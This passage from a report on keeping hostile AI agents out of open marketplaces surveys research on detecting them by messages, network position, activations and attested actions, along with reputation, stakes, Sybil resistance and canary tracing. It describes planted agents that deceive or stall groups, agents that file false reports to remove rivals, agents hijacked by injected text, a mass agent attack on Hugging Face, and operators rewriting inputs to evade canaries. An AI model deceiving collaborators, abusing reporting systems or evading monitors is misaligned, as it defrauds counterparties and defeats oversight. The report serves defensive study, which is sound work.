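where Q(z) is the probability of that choice if the environment ignores the strategy, U(z) is the agent's expected payoff, and *N* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The sign of β determines whether the environment is friendly or adversarial, and its size determines how strongly the environment reacts. In the experiment, the machine's default was to put the reward behind the first arm 40% of the time. The formula then gives these average rates of success:

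| Machine | β | Coin-flipping player | Predictable player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Friendly | 1 | 50% | 72% |
| Adversarial | −1 | 50% | 28% |
| Very adversarial | −2 | 50% | 13% |

Ortega and Legg suggest detecting a reaction by measuring whether the environment's choices still depend on the agent's private strategy after allowing for its visible actions. The supplier could test the dealer's agent this way by having the purchasing agent secretly set its maximum price to €8 or €10 a metre at random before each negotiation, then send the same opening messages either way. If the dealer's first offers are consistently higher when the limit is €10, the dealer has somehow learned the limit. The supplier can run this test on any outsider's agent, but the test needs many negotiations and assumes that the dealer's attitude stays the same throughout.

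The definition covers only exploitation of a strategy, which is narrower than hostility. For example, a fraudster who takes the same deposit from every customer counts as indifferent because he doesn't react to anyone's strategy.

### Evidence from messages and questioning

Language-model agents leave much more text than Avalon players do, but a hostile agent can write text that looks cooperative. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, planted one such agent in groups that otherwise worked honestly. They gave it one of four strategies, and each of them resembles something that honest agents do:

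| Strategy | What the hostile agent does | Honest agent that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal fixation | Keeps arguing for a workable but inferior solution | One that prefers cautious solutions |
| Reframing misalignment | Moves the group onto a related but different problem | One that misunderstood the task |
| Fake injection | Presents invented facts as common knowledge | One that repeats a false claim it read |
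| Execution delay | Prolongs the work with needless checks and detail | One that is very thorough |

In groups without a leader, reframing lowered the share of programming tasks solved from 84% to 51%, and fake injection lowered it to 55%. Larger groups gave no protection, and under reframing accuracy fell from 56% with three agents to 31% with six. Delay barely affects correctness but costs money. On a set of school maths problems, accuracy stayed at about 95% while the number of tokens used rose by half.

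Xie and colleagues' detector, AgentXposed, borrows from personality psychology and police interrogation. It works in three stages:

1. A language model reads each agent's role and early messages and scores it from 1 to 10 on the six traits of HEXACO, a personality model that includes honesty and humility.
2. It updates the scores as the work proceeds. If they have moved by more than one point on average, questioning begins.
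3. It asks follow-up questions that depend on the agent's previous answers and updates the scores after each reply. The size of the total change determines which agent it names.

The F1 score ranged from 65% to 81%, depending on the strategy and how the group was organised. Suboptimal fixation was the easiest to detect and delay the hardest. For delay in groups without a leader, recall was 56% and precision 76%. At those rates, a detector that found 45 of 80 planted agents would also accuse 14 innocent ones. Two undisguised attacks, one of which gave the agent an openly manipulative personality, were much easier to catch, with F1 scores above 89% in groups with a coordinator.

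These figures come from multiple-choice tasks in which every agent ran GPT-4o-mini and one had been told to misbehave. Precision would be lower on a platform where most groups contain no hostile agent, since every accusation in such a group is false. The method also measures change, so an agent that is obstructive from its first message may show little of it, while an honest agent that takes on a new role halfway through can show a lot. Xie and colleagues list changing roles as a limitation of their work.

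A platform can use AgentXposed on outsiders' agents because it needs only visible messages and public descriptions of roles. But an outsider's agent can decline to answer AgentXposed's questions or pass them to a well-behaved model.

### Scoring agents by their place in the network

Judging each agent's messages separately ignores who influenced whom. Graph-based detectors treat agents as points and messages as arrows between them. A typical detector converts each agent's text into a list of numbers, repeatedly combines that list with those the agent receives from its neighbours, and then turns the result into a suspicion score.

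In a toy version, one number measures how unusual an agent's message is. A scores 0.9, while B and C score 0.2 each. A writes to B, B writes to C, and C writes to A. If the detector gives an agent's own number a weight of 0.8 and the incoming one a weight of 0.2, one update produces

```
A:  0.8 × 0.9  +  0.2 × 0.2  =  0.76
B:  0.8 × 0.2  +  0.2 × 0.9  =  0.34
C:  0.8 × 0.2  +  0.2 × 0.2  =  0.20
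```

B's score has risen because B heard from A. This helps if A's message misled B, but is unfair to B if B ignored it. Real detectors use long lists of numbers and learn the weights from data. For example, G-Safeguard learns from interaction graphs in which the malicious agents are labelled, while BlindGuard learns without such labels.

*When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested both against attacks with inconspicuous wording. In synchronous groups, where all agents work in common rounds, G-Safeguard's F1 score averaged about 0.71. In asynchronous groups, where agents act whenever they have work, it fell to 0.43, and the detector flagged almost half of the benign agents. Messages in asynchronous groups arrive late and in varying order, so the graph no longer resembles the ones used in training. The results varied widely between runs, and they come from researchers who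 were presenting a rival detector.

Agents on an open marketplace rarely work in rounds, so the asynchronous results are the relevant ones. Because a platform carries outsiders' messages, it can build a graph that includes these agents. The graph will be incomplete if the agents also communicate elsewhere, and one operator's agents can coordinate without sending any messages through the platform.

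### Evidence from inside the model

Xu and colleagues' system, AcMAS, examines a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text. They reasoned that a misled agent's activations may look abnormal even if its messages look normal. One of their attacks planted plausible passages about acoustics to make agents answer "no" when asked whether hertz measure pitch. Other attacks falsified a tool's output or put false information in an agent's memory.

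AcMAS records the activations in the model's last layer when the agent finishes a response. It first does this for runs known to be benign, scales each list of numbers to the same length and averages them into a prototype, μ. For a new response with activations *h*, the divergence is

δ = 1 − cos(h, μ),

where the cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. AcMAS flags the agent if δ exceeds 0.12, which corresponds to an angle of about 28 degrees. In synchronous groups, it also adjusts the prototype after each round, using the agents it has not flagged.

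The averages over five sets of attacks, all with the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, were:

| Detector | F1, synchronous | F1, asynchronous | Benign agents flagged, synchronous | Benign agents flagged, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcMAS | 0.94 | 0.93 | 5% | 6% |
| G-Safeguard | 0.71 | 0.43 | 23% | 48% |
| BlindGuard | 0.56 | 0.33 | 33% | 55% |

The paper's summary gives baseline scores of 0.72 for synchronous groups and 0.38 for asynchronous groups. The first is G-Safeguard's score, while the second matches the average of G-Safeguard's and BlindGuard's scores. AcMAS's asynchronous lead over G-Safeguard alone is 0.50, which is still very large but slightly less than the 0.55 in the summary.

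The method also adds only about three milliseconds per response, and about 50 benign runs are enough to build a usable prototype. It performs worse at first when the agents move to a new kind of task. Xu and colleagues leave open what happens if an attacker shifts the activations gradually, so that the prototype moves with them.

A platform can use AcMAS only on models that it hosts or whose host cooperates. If the dealer's agent runs on the dealer's computer or calls a commercial model through an API, the platform receives text but no activations. The dealer could run the detector and attest to having done so, provided the model runs inside the attested system. But the platform would also need to know where the benign runs came from. If a fraudster builds the prototype from his own agent's ordinary sales conversations, the detector will treat fraud as normal.

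### Evidence from actions

AEGIS attests whether an agent's actions fit its authorised job, without trying to determine what the agent is thinking. *Attestation is All You Need* describes the system for computing clusters that many research groups share. A program called a scheduler starts jobs on such a cluster and assigns them to machines.

Before a job starts, AEGIS creates a profile of what the agent may do. The user can write the profile, choose a template, or have a language model derive it from the task description. The profile lists the files and tools the agent may use, the network addresses it may contact, how much data it may send, and whether it may exchange data with other agents. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job number, so nobody can substitute a more permissive one.

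A small program in each machine's operating system then records when the agent opens a file, starts a program, or sends data over the network. Every second it sends a signed record to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. For instance, an agent analysing genomes for one project has no reason to read another project's files, even if its user's account can open them.

The verifier also looks for combinations of actions by different agents. One hijacked agent might copy confidential data into a shared folder, and another might read the data and send it out in an ordinary request to its model provider. Each agent's behaviour looks plausible on its own. AEGIS raises an alert when one agent writes to a location and another reads from it within a set time, unless their profiles allow them to share data.

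On real hardware, AEGIS detected all four types of attack in three trials each, about half a second after the attack began. By then the agents had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes, enough to contain a password. In a separate controlled study, switching off any one of four specialised checks let exactly one of the attacks through. The checks therefore fit these four attacks closely, and the results are a poor guide to how well AEGIS would detect other types of attack.

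AEGIS raised no alerts during 42 benign actions in six workflows. By the rule of three, its false alarm rate could still be as high as about 7% per action, even if the actions count as independent trials. AEGIS also can't detect a harmful action that the profile permits.

A platform can apply all of this to an outsider's agent that runs on the platform's own machines. If the agent runs elsewhere, the platform can check only its requests to shared folders, tools and payment services. For instance, the workspace could let the dealer's agent read the tubing drawing and submit one offer. It could also block any invoice with an unregistered bank account, whatever caused the change.

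### Malice, error, disagreement and hijacking

None of these methods measures intent directly, and all of them can flag an honest agent. A platform can often tell whether a flagged agent is hostile or honest by investigating further.

Honest errors tend to disappear when someone points them out. In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, an agent recommends a software library that doesn't exist, the others adopt it, and the program fails. An honest agent could have invented the library too. The platform can check whether the library exists and show the agent the result. If the agent then repeats the claim, or if its errors all favour one party as in the invoice test, it probably isn't just careless.

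Disagreement is harder to handle because a detector that looks for unusual behaviour tends to flag whoever is in the minority. Suppose the freight company's agent insists on a slower route because it expects a port strike. It delays the group and rejects the cheapest plan, so it resembles both the fixated agent and the delaying one, but it may be the only agent with the right information. The others should ask for evidence they can check, such as the port's announcement, before treating persistence as a sign of hostility. Removing dissenters also makes a group easier to mislead, because a hostile majority can expel the agents that object. One operator may be able to create such a majority out of false identities.

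The platform is right to flag a hijacked agent, since it does cause harm, but blaming the agent's operator would be a mistake. The order of events can help show whether an agent was hijacked. If the dealer's agent behaved normally until it read the trade newsletter and then changed the bank account, the newsletter is the most likely cause. The platform therefore needs timestamped records of what each agent read as well as what it wrote. Without them, it may blame an agent that only repeated another agent's false claim.

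### Isolating a suspect or restoring it

A platform can remove a suspect agent from the group or try to return it to its proper task. Xie and colleagues compared the two approaches for agents with suboptimal fixation. Removal raised accuracy by around ten percentage points in several tests of knowledge and arithmetic, but it worsened results on programming tasks, perhaps because the group lost a worker. Reminding the suspect agent of its role and task, in a message written as if from the client, improved the programming results by two to four points.

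AcMAS can restore an agent more directly by changing its activations and generating the response again:

h′ = h + λ(μ − h), with λ = (δ − 0.12) / (0.35 − 0.12).

AcMAS keeps λ between 0 and 1 and applies a stronger correction when the divergence is larger. At a divergence of 0.20, λ is about 0.35, so the activations move roughly a third of the way towards the prototype.

With this correction, groups completed 98% of their tasks on average, compared with 83% when G-Safeguard detected suspects and isolated them. The attacks succeeded 3% of the time instead of 13%. A task counted as completed if the group produced a final answer, right or wrong, but Xu and colleagues report that correction also restored near-perfect performance on three sets of tasks with known answers.

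Part of AcMAS's advantage comes from better detection, so comparing correction with isolation is fairer when AcMAS finds the suspects in both cases. On questions that five specialised agents had to answer together, completion was 98% with correction and 68% with isolation. Isolation does badly there because each agent does a step that the next one needs. A group with a spare agent for each role would probably complete more after isolation. Attacks also still succeeded 15% of the time after isolation, which is odd. The 68% and 15% figures are identical to those for G-Safeguard on the same questions, even though AcMAS detected far more of the attacks.

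A platform can't edit the activations of an outsider's agent, but it can take milder steps than expelling it. AEGIS responds to minor violations by slowing the agent down, then withdraws its access to shared files, suspends its job, and finally ends the job and revokes the agent's credentials. In the shared workspace, the platform could hold the dealer's invoice but let the agent keep discussing delivery dates, which would limit the harm a hostile agent could do with little disruption to a harmless one.

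The platform can then ask the dealer to restart the agent in a fresh session, without the newsletter or anything the agent stored after reading it. If the restarted agent gives the correct bank account, that supports the hijacking explanation. If it gives the thief's account again, the cause may be the agent's instructions, its tools or its operator. A fraudster can also blame a hijacking and behave well after the restart, so the platform should trust the explanation less each time the same operator uses it.

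## Owners, copies and reputation

A platform can become more sceptical of an operator's repeated excuses only if it recognises the operator each time. A record of good conduct is attached to a name or a key, but an operator can abandon the name or replace almost everything behind it. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a call for research proposals, notes that people can copy, modify and delete agents or deploy them at scale, which complicates familiar approaches to identity and reputation.

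Suppose the metals dealer's agent has filled 400 orders without a complaint, and the dealer now runs 50 copies of it under the same key. Each copy reads different text, so one could be hijacked while the others are not, and it would still benefit from the record of those 400 orders. The dealer can also change the agent while keeping its name. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* describes an attacker who registers a valid identifier, builds a high reputation and then secretly swaps in a malicious model.

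The dealer could also sell the name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) cites an economic model in which trade in names makes reputation weaker evidence of skill, but not worthless. In a related model, the chance to sell a good name gives its owner a reason to behave well until the sale, but does not protect the buyer's first customers. An agent that has kept three deposits can return under a new name and look like any honest newcomer.

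### One operator with many names

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many independent participants. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* examines whether computers that know nothing about each other can prevent this without a trusted authority. Two strangers can directly prove they are separate only by doing something one party could not do alone.

For example, a verifier can send each stranger a random value *y* and ask for values *x* and *z* such that the hash of *x*, *y* and *z* together ends in *n* zero bits. Each additional bit doubles the expected work, while checking the answer takes a single hash. If the time limit is tight, a party with one ordinary computer can answer for only one name. Douceur proved four limits on tests of this kind:

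1. A party with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can present ρ names. If the test has to admit a hobbyist's laptop, a fraudster with the computing power of 1,000 laptops gets 1,000 names.
2. The verifier must test all names at the same time. Otherwise one computer can pass the test for one name after another.
3. If the group accepts anyone whom *q* members vouch for, attackers who hold *q* names can vouch for as many more as they like.
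4. If the honest members don't coordinate the times of their tests, even the weakest attacker can present one name for every *q* honest members. With 100 honest members and five vouchers required, he gets 20 names.

Cloud computing makes such tests even weaker, because an operator can rent a thousand machines for the minute of the test and then return them. A storage test can run longer, because the verifier can keep requesting random excerpts of data it told each participant to store. But the test works only if the data fills most of a participant's storage, which leaves little room for anything else.

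### How many hostile votes a group can tolerate

False names are especially harmful when a group relies on votes. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease asked how many traitors a group can tolerate if its loyal members must agree on one plan.

Suppose a coordinating agent orders a freight agent and a warehouse agent to ship some tubing. The freight agent receives "ship", but the warehouse agent reports that it received "hold". Either the coordinator gave conflicting orders or the warehouse agent is lying, and the freight agent sees the same messages in both cases. A fourth agent solves the problem, because the three recipients can exchange what they heard and follow the majority. In general, a group of *n* agents can tolerate *f* hostile ones only if

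n ≥ 3f + 1.

Lamport and colleagues prove this by contradiction. If a smaller group could solve the problem, three generals could each simulate about a third of that group and so solve the three-general case, which is impossible.

Now suppose ten honest agents vote, and one operator adds hostile copies:

```
4 copies:   n = 14,   3 × 4 + 1 = 13   →   enough agents
5 copies:   n = 15,   3 × 5 + 1 = 16   →   one agent too few
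```

The group can therefore tolerate at most four copies. With five, no protocol based on ordinary messages can guarantee that the honest agents will agree, although a particular attack might still fail.

Hijacking a member does more damage than adding a copy because it also removes an honest voter. If no copies are added, the original group of ten can tolerate only three hijacked members. If several members run the same model, one planted text might hijack them all, and checking their owners would not prevent it.

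Signatures remove the three-to-one limit. If nobody can forge or alter a signed order, the freight agent can compare the signed orders and see that the coordinator sent two different ones. Lamport and colleagues show that loyal members can then agree on an order however many traitors there are, but the order may be a bad one. Each copy can have its own valid key, so if the ten honest agents split six to four over which carrier to hire, three copies can side with the four and win the vote seven to six.

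### Why newcomers have to pay

A new name helps a cheater only if others treat newcomers well. Friedman and Resnick study this in a game where players meet in random pairs. Two players who cooperate get one point each. A player who cheats a cooperating partner gets two points, and the partner loses one. If both cheat, both get nothing. Everyone can see the history of every name, and a new name is free.

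If players trusted newcomers as much as veterans, a player could cheat, gain an extra point and start again under a new name. To prevent this, newcomers have to lose at least one point. In one solution, newcomers cooperate with veterans, but veterans cheat them about half the time (the exact share depends on how long players stay). A cheated newcomer gets −1 instead of 1, so newcomers lose one point on average, just enough to remove the temptation. The veteran gains only one of the two points that the newcomer loses, so the arrangement wastes about half a point per newcomer.

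If a share α of the players leaves each round and newcomers replace them, the average payoff is

1 − α / (2 − α).

With α = 0.1 this is about 0.95, compared with 1 if everyone always cooperated. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does substantially better. If players never made mistakes, they could trust newcomers and threaten to stop all cooperation after a single act of cheating. But when players do make mistakes, a single one would trigger that threat and end all cooperation.

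In real markets, newcomers may have to accept worse terms. New sellers on the auction site eBay may get lower prices, and among traders of *Magic* playing cards, the person without a reputation sends his card first. The eight per cent discount on the tubing could be a concession of this kind, but a fraudster can offer any discount on tubing that he will never deliver. Such terms discourage fraud only if the newcomer gives something up before the other side takes a risk, as the dealer could do by shipping the first order before the supplier pays.

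### Binding agents to people and firms

An authority that gives each participant exactly one identity could prevent Sybil attacks altogether. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that researchers cite this remedy more than any other. But Douceur gives no method for enforcing the one-identity limit. In practice, somebody has to check manually or in person, which is slow and expensive. The authority also has to find and revoke stolen identities.

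Companies have begun to sell checks that link an agent to a verified person. Biometric Update reports that Incode uses facial biometrics to verify the person who authorises an agent, and that Shufti issues revocable credentials linked to verified individuals. Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity have proposed a framework to help websites establish who is behind an agent.

If a reputation record belongs to a verified person, replacing the model or restarting the agent doesn't erase it. But one verified person can run 50 agents, so a platform should count votes and reviews per person. Limits per firm are weaker unless the platform checks who owns each firm, because a fraudster can register several companies. Fraudsters can also pay other people to use their identities.

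A platform can limit people to one name each without learning who they are. Friedman and Resnick propose "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers, which use a cryptographic technique known as a blind signature:

1. Maria, the supplier's purchasing manager, creates a new key pair and disguises the public key by multiplying it by a random number. She signs her request with the key of her real identity.
2. An intermediary checks that Maria has no identifier for this marketplace yet, then signs the disguised key without seeing the original.
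3. Maria removes the disguise. The intermediary's signature remains valid for the new public key, and she can now trade under it.

The intermediary knows that Maria has an identifier but not which one. She should wait a random amount of time before using it, or the intermediary could guess which one is hers from the timing. If Maria cheats, she can't get a second identifier for that marketplace.

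### Refundable stakes

A platform can also require a stake, a deposit that it returns unless the agent breaks the rules. Suppose the stake is €1,000. A benign agent with a 1% chance of losing it through a wrong decision loses €10 on average, while a hostile agent that the platform catches half the time loses €500.

Let *S* be the stake, *w* the chance of wrongful loss and *c* the chance of catching a cheat. A benign agent will pay if its expected profit *b* is more than *wS*. A hostile agent will stay away if its expected gain *g* is less than *cS*. Only benign agents pay if

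g / c < S < b / w.

A €1,000 stake deters the hostile agent without driving away the benign one only if the hostile agent expects to gain less than €500 and the benign one expects to earn more than €10. A fraudster who expects €3,000 in deposits will pay the stake and cheat. The stake would have to exceed €6,000 to deter him, and would then cost a benign agent more than €60 on average. If honest dealers expect to earn only €50, any stake large enough to deter the fraudster will also drive them away. Dealers who expect to earn more may still not have €6,000 to put up.

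A further problem is that a stake can deter rich attackers less than poor ones. In Friedman and Resnick's example about entry fees, money matters only a hundredth as much to wealthy players as to poor ones. An expected loss of €500 would then deter a wealthy attacker no more than €5 would deter a poor one. To have the full effect, the stake would have to rise to €100,000, which would raise a benign agent's average loss to €1,000. This matters most when the attacker wants something other than money, as when a competitor wants to ruin the marketplace. An attacker who only wants money still compares his expected gain with his expected loss, however rich he is.

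Stakes also make false names expensive. The five copies that defeat ten honest voters would have to stake €5,000 and would lose €2,500 of it on average, so the attack is profitable only if controlling the decision is worth more than €2,500. But somebody has to decide who forfeits a stake, and both *w* and *c* depend on how accurately they decide.

### Sanctions among language-model agents

One way to find cheats is to let agents report each other. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested this in three simulations: marketing agents on social media, competing chatbots, and fishing companies that share a lake. Half the agents in each group were bad. In one version, the researchers had trained the bad agents' model on harmful advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. In three others, they prompted the bad agents to win at all costs, and two of these prompts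 also suggested or ordered abuse of the reporting system.

Under the simplest rule, any report removed its target immediately. The specially trained agents discovered on their own that they could remove competitors with false reports. In the social media and chatbot simulations, good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing simulation, the same bad agents reported mostly real violations, probably because other companies' overfishing also harmed them.

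Ye and Steinhardt then tried four other rules. "Checked" has a small language model check each report before removing anyone. "Backfire" also removes the reporter if the check rejects the report. "RepVote" gives more weight to agents whose earlier reports were correct, and "EscRepVote" adds a penalty that grows with each false report. If an agent has filed *v* valid and *u* false reports, its reputation under EscRepVote is

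ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + u)).

A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. With *k* = 3, one false report lowers it to 1/3, a second to 1/6 and a third to about 1/10. The platform checks a suspect only when the reputations of the agents that reported it add up to at least 2/3, so an agent that has made one false report needs others to report the same suspect.

The table gives the results for the specially trained bad agents. The score measures how well a rule removes bad agents while sparing good ones, and random removal scores 1.

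| Rule | Social media | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on any report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of simulation and bad agent. Backfire was best in five of the six cases where prompts encouraged false reports, but it also removed good agents for honest mistakes. Checking alone was less reliable. Ye and Steinhardt write that it beat immediate removal in all 12 cases, but in one case both rules score 0.92 in their table, slightly worse than random.

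The simulations did not allow removed agents to return. On an open marketplace, an agent whose reputation has fallen to 1/3 could register again under a new name and start at 2/3. Giving new names almost no weight would prevent this, but the platform would then ignore an honest newcomer who reports a real fraud. EscRepVote therefore needs one of the limits on new names if it is to work on an open marketplace.

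### Tracing an agent to an account

Stakes and verified identities require the operator to register beforehand. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to trace an agent that has no credentials, if it uses a model that a vendor hosts. The victim sees what the agent does but not whose account pays for the model. The vendor has the account and the logs but doesn't see what the agent does elsewhere. The protocol connects the two with a canary, a recognisable piece of content:

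1. An authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, secretly chooses one or more canaries and puts them in a message, page or file that the agent will read.
2. It records when the agent reads them.
3. It sends the canaries and a narrow time window to each participating vendor.
4. Each vendor searches the model inputs from that window and lists the matching sessions. It can then warn or suspend the account's owner, or pass the result to investigators.

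A lexical canary is an exact string, such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a support message. The search found every code the researchers put into conversations or planted in the hacking tasks. On web pages, the main risk was that ordinary software would remove the code before the model saw it, so visible text was the safest place. A malicious operator can easily defeat this method by having another program rewrite everything the agent receives.

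A semantic canary is a combination of ordinary properties of the text, such as the writer's mood, topic and habits of speech. It survives rewriting better because the agent needs some of this information to do its job. In the tests on conversations, the authority chose from a list of 30 properties. There are 142,506 ways to choose five, so even an operator who knows the list doesn't know which combination to remove. The vendor uses a classifier to detect the properties and reports a match if a session contains enough of them.

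| Five properties planted | Conversations | Web pages | Hacking tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties needed for a match | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Marked sessions found, no evasion | 96.4% | 96.9% | 96.4% |
| Found after general rephrasing | 83.1% | 96.2% | 92.9% |
| Found after rewriting by someone who knows the list | 19.2% | 93.9% | 71.4% |
| Unmarked sessions matched by mistake | 1.5% | 10.6% | 3.6% |

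The results for web pages and hacking tasks may be too favourable, because the marked texts were longer than the unmarked ones and the researchers did not correct for this. The tubing negotiation most resembles the conversations, where informed rewriting defeats the five-property version. In another test with nine properties, such rewriting lowered detection only from 100% to 84.7%. It also doubled the length of the messages and removed 27% of their numbers, which would seriously handicap an agent that negotiates prices. An operator could instead discard every conversation that might contain a canary, but in one test this also discarded 84% of the unmarked conversations.

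False matches are a bigger obstacle than the table suggests. If 10,000 conversations fall within the time window, an error rate of 1.5% produces 150 false matches. A stricter setting, which required six of nine properties, found 79% of marked conversations and had an error rate of 0.2%, which would still produce 20 false matches. Sending a second message with a new set of canaries would reduce that number. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one wrong conversation matches both times is about 4%, while the right one matches both times 62% of the time.

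The method works only if the vendor cooperates by keeping its customers' inputs, linking them to accounts and searching them on request. Chocron and colleagues assume that the vendor is honest and exclude agents whose operators run the model on their own machines. The account that the search finds may also not belong to the culprit. The ARTEX agents, for example, ran on stolen keys, so a canary would have led to the victims of the theft, though the vendor could still have cut off the agents' access.

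### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how long such a search can take without a protocol. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face dated the attack from 9 to 13 July and counted about 17,600 actions. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July. The two companies then took another week to discover whose agents were responsible:

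- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that autonomous AI agents had attacked it, but it didn't know whose they were. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack, apparently unaware of its own part in it.
- **19 July:** OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems.
- **20 July:** OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some login credentials that it had found during its investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.
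- **21 July:** OpenAI publicly disclosed its agents' role.

Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* is the source for the exchanges on 16 and 20 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face stopped the attack two days after detecting it, so it could defend itself without knowing who was behind the agents. But it could not ask their operator to switch them off.

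Counting the agents took even longer. In late August, the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported METR's finding that about 700 agents had taken part, not the one or two people had assumed. Names also misled investigators. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes a 30 July correction in which Hugging Face stated that an unknown third party had set up one outside system used in the attack and labelled it CyberGym, the name of an existing project.

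The same revoked credentials turned up in both investigations, so they worked as an accidental lexical canary. Hugging Face could have planted a file with a unique name and asked vendors to search for that name at the minute an agent opened the file. That might have saved days, but only if OpenAI had searched its internal test runs as well as its customers' accounts.

### Accountability and privacy

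Canary tracing lets most operators remain anonymous, because the authority looks for an owner only after an incident. Chocron and colleagues would accept requests only from authorised parties, log each request, have the vendor run the search internally and have someone review each match before anyone acts on it. The vendor must still store its customers' conversations and scan those of everyone active during the period searched.

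The authority also decides where to place the canary, so a government could put one on an opposition website and ask vendors which accounts' agents had read the page. A vendor should therefore ask for evidence that the particular agent caused harm before searching, and any request for the owner's name should need a court's approval.

Once-in-a-lifetime identifiers protect privacy better, because even the intermediary can't connect a name with a person. Friedman and Resnick have in mind groups such as online forums for people with AIDS, whose members need anonymity but also need to keep out impostors. Such a group only needs to be able to exclude a cheat permanently. The bicycle supplier also needs someone to sue if its deposit disappears, so it could accept price quotes from anonymous sellers but pay in advance only if someone has verified who owns the selling firm.

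## Combining evidence to decide on access

The supplier may now have several pieces of evidence about the metals dealer's agent, such as a valid signature, a probable model name, some test results and a short trading record. None of them settles whether the agent is hostile, but the supplier still has to answer the offer. It can use probability theory to combine the evidence, then weigh the result against what it would lose from each kind of mistake.

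### Why most flagged agents can be honest

Suppose 1% of the agents on a marketplace are hostile, and a test flags 90% of the hostile ones and 5% of the benign ones. Among 10,000 agents, the results would be:

| | Hostile | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged agents, about 15%, are hostile. The test is fairly accurate, but there are so many benign agents that the 5% it wrongly flags outnumber all the hostile ones.

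Bayes' rule gives the same answer and makes it easy to add further evidence. It multiplies the odds of hostility before the test by the test's likelihood ratio:

```
Before the test:         1 : 99                 1%
After one flag:          1 × 18 : 99            15%
After two flags:         1 × 18 × 18 : 99       77%
```

A flag has a ratio of 18 because its probability is 0.90 for a hostile agent and 0.05 for a non-hostile one. A pass has a ratio of 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105, so an agent with one flag and one pass has only a 1.9% probability of being hostile.

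The 77% requires the two tests to be independent among hostile agents and also among benign ones. If the second test always gives the same result as the first, the probability stays at 15% however many times the supplier runs it. Real tests usually fall somewhere in between. For instance, a careless agent that opens every file in a folder will find both the decoy password and the rival dealers' quotes. The table assumes that the second test simply repeats the first result in some share of cases and is independent in the rest:

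| Share of cases in which the second test repeats the first | Probability of hostility after two flags |
|---|---|
| 0% | 77% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 100% | 15% |

Even a 10% overlap makes the second test much weaker evidence, because it nearly triples the share of benign agents flagged by the first test that the second also flags, from 5% to 14.5%. The supplier can estimate the overlap by running both tests on agents it already trusts and counting how many fail both. Without that estimate, it should treat two similar tests as little more evidence than one.

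Stefan Axelsson applied this reasoning to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Intrusion detection systems search a computer's records for signs of a break-in. Axelsson considered a network that produces a million records a day, of which 20 come from attacks. A detector that catches every attack must still limit false alarms to about one in 100,000 innocent records for two thirds of its alarms to be real. He concluded that the false alarm rate, more than the detection rate, limits how useful such a system can be.

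Hostile agents may make up a much larger share of a marketplace than attacks did of Axelsson's records, but nobody knows the precise share. If it is 0.1%, an agent flagged once by the test above has a 2% probability of being hostile. If it is 10%, the probability is 67%. A platform that reports a "risk score" without the assumed share of hostile agents omits the most important number for interpreting that score.

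### When to stop testing

The supplier can run tests one at a time and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, without deciding in advance how many to run. The statistician Abraham Wald developed this method for inspecting goods during the Second World War and published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

The verifier first chooses two acceptable error rates. Let α be the chance of classifying a benign agent as hostile, and β the chance of classifying a hostile one as benign. After each test, the verifier multiplies the likelihood ratios so far to get *L*, then follows this rule:

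- If *L* is at least (1 − β)/α, it stops and classifies the agent as hostile.
- If *L* is at most β/(1 − α), it stops and classifies the agent as benign.
- Otherwise it runs another test.

If the supplier in the earlier decoy password example can plant a fresh decoy each time, each decoy the agent uses multiplies *L* by 10, and each one it leaves alone multiplies *L* by 0.625. With α at 1% and β at 2%, the thresholds are 98 and about 0.02. An agent that uses the first two decoys fails immediately because *L* reaches 100. If it uses none, the supplier clears it after nine decoys.

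On average, the supplier needs about 12 trials to classify a benign agent and eight or nine to classify a hostile one. A test with a fixed number of trials would need 20 to keep both error rates within the same limits. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer trials on average. The calculation again assumes independent results, so it does not hold for an agent that recognises every decoy.

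Wald's two error rates also don't account for the share of agents that are hostile. If that share is 1%, about half the agents that reach the upper threshold of 98 are benign. The supplier can correct this by starting *L* at the prior odds of 1/99 instead of 1. *L* is then the current odds that the agent is hostile, and the supplier can set its thresholds by how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

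### The cost of each mistake

Let *H* be the loss from admitting a hostile agent and *R* the loss from refusing a benign one. If the agent is hostile with probability *p*, admitting it costs *pH* on average and refusing it costs (1 − *p*)*R*. The verifier should refuse if

p > R / (R + H).

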